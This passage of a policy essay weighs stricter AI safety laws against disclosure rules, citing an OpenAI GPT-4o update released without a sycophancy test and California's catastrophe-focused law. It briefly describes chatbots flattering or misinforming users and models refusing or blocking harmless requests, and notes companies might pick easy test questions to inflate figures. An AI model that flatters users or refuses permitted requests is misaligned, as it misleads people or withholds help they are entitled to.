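The main argument for stricter rules is that companies still largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough, while competing to release it quickly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. California's law would not have required one, because it covers mainly catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice falls outside that definition, so victims must rely on consumer law and lawsuits.

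Opponents reply that nobody yet knows how to measure safety well, so a law could make companies optimize for a poor test. Compliance also costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. And if a law punishes harmful answers but not needless refusals, companies will treat C in the formula above as close to zero and block too much.

Rescorla considers safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and argues that policy should focus on the consequences of misuse. For fraud, that would mean checking large payments more carefully instead of trying to stop every fake voice. This approach makes sense against determined criminals, but it offers less to someone whom a chatbot has flattered or misinformed, because that person was not trying to misuse anything.

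These objections are stronger against laws that dictate what a model must refuse than against laws that require companies to disclose more. Requiring companies to publish how often their filters miss harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones would cost a large company little. Companies might choose easy test questions to make their figures look good, so independent auditors would have to choose the questions or draw them from real traffic. Using real traffic would give one more organization access to private conversations.
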